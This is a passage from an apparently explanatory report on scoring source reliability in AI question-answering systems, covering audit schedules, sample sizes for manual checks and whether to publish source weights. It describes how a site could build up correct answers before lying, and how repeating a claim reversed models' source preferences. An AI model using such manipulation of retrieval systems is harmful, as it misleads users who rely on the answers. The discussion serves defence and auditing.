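| Remove each source and repeat the estimation | For every important answer | Dependence on one source |
| Exchange two sources' reliability figures in the prompt | When the model or prompt changes | The model ignores the figures |
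| Copy words from an answer into an uncited passage | When the model or prompt changes | Citations follow matching words |
| Have a person compare passages with the extracted claims | Every month | Misread pages |
| Repeat the search with other wording or another search tool | Every month | Missing sources |
| Score the sources on new labelled questions | Every three months | Reliability estimates that are wrong or out of date |

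The intervals are suggestions, and a system that handles medical or legal questions may need shorter ones. The tests that use a model should be run several times because, as Ravikiran and Vohra note, a hosted model may give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the least random setting.

The sample for a manual check can be fairly small. If the program misreads 5 percent of passages, the probability of finding at least one error in a random sample of 60 is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 percent. To have the same probability of finding an error that affects one passage in 1,000, the sample would need about 3,000 passages.

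### Whether to publish the weights

The main objection to publishing weights is that manipulators can work out how many correct answers a site needs before a lie will succeed. The new site had given 98 correct answers when its owner lied about the car park, which was more than it needed to outweigh S1 and S2. An owner who knew the weights could have lied after only 64, without having to guess.

Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection. Nobody had published source weights for the 13 models that Schuster and colleagues tested, but showing a social media claim twice reversed every model's preference for a government agency. A manipulator can use repetition without knowing the weights and test other tricks by trial and error. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice that a site with 64 routine answers can outweigh the two best sites.

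Outsiders could check nearly all Community Notes decisions because the code and data were public. Marchal and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems should be falsifiable before people trust them to judge knowledge, and that technical provenance records should support this. Comparing the same system with public and secret weights would show how much disclosure helps manipulators. Without such a test, the case for publishing is strongest where many people rely on the answers and outsiders have the time and skill to check them.

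A builder can also publish different parts at different times. The formulas, the meaning of each score and the records of past answers can be public, while the current weights stay private until the next estimation replaces them. Independent auditors should see everything, and each source should be able to see and dispute its own record. The labelled questions should stay secret until the builder has used them, because a source that knew them in advance could take care over only those answers.
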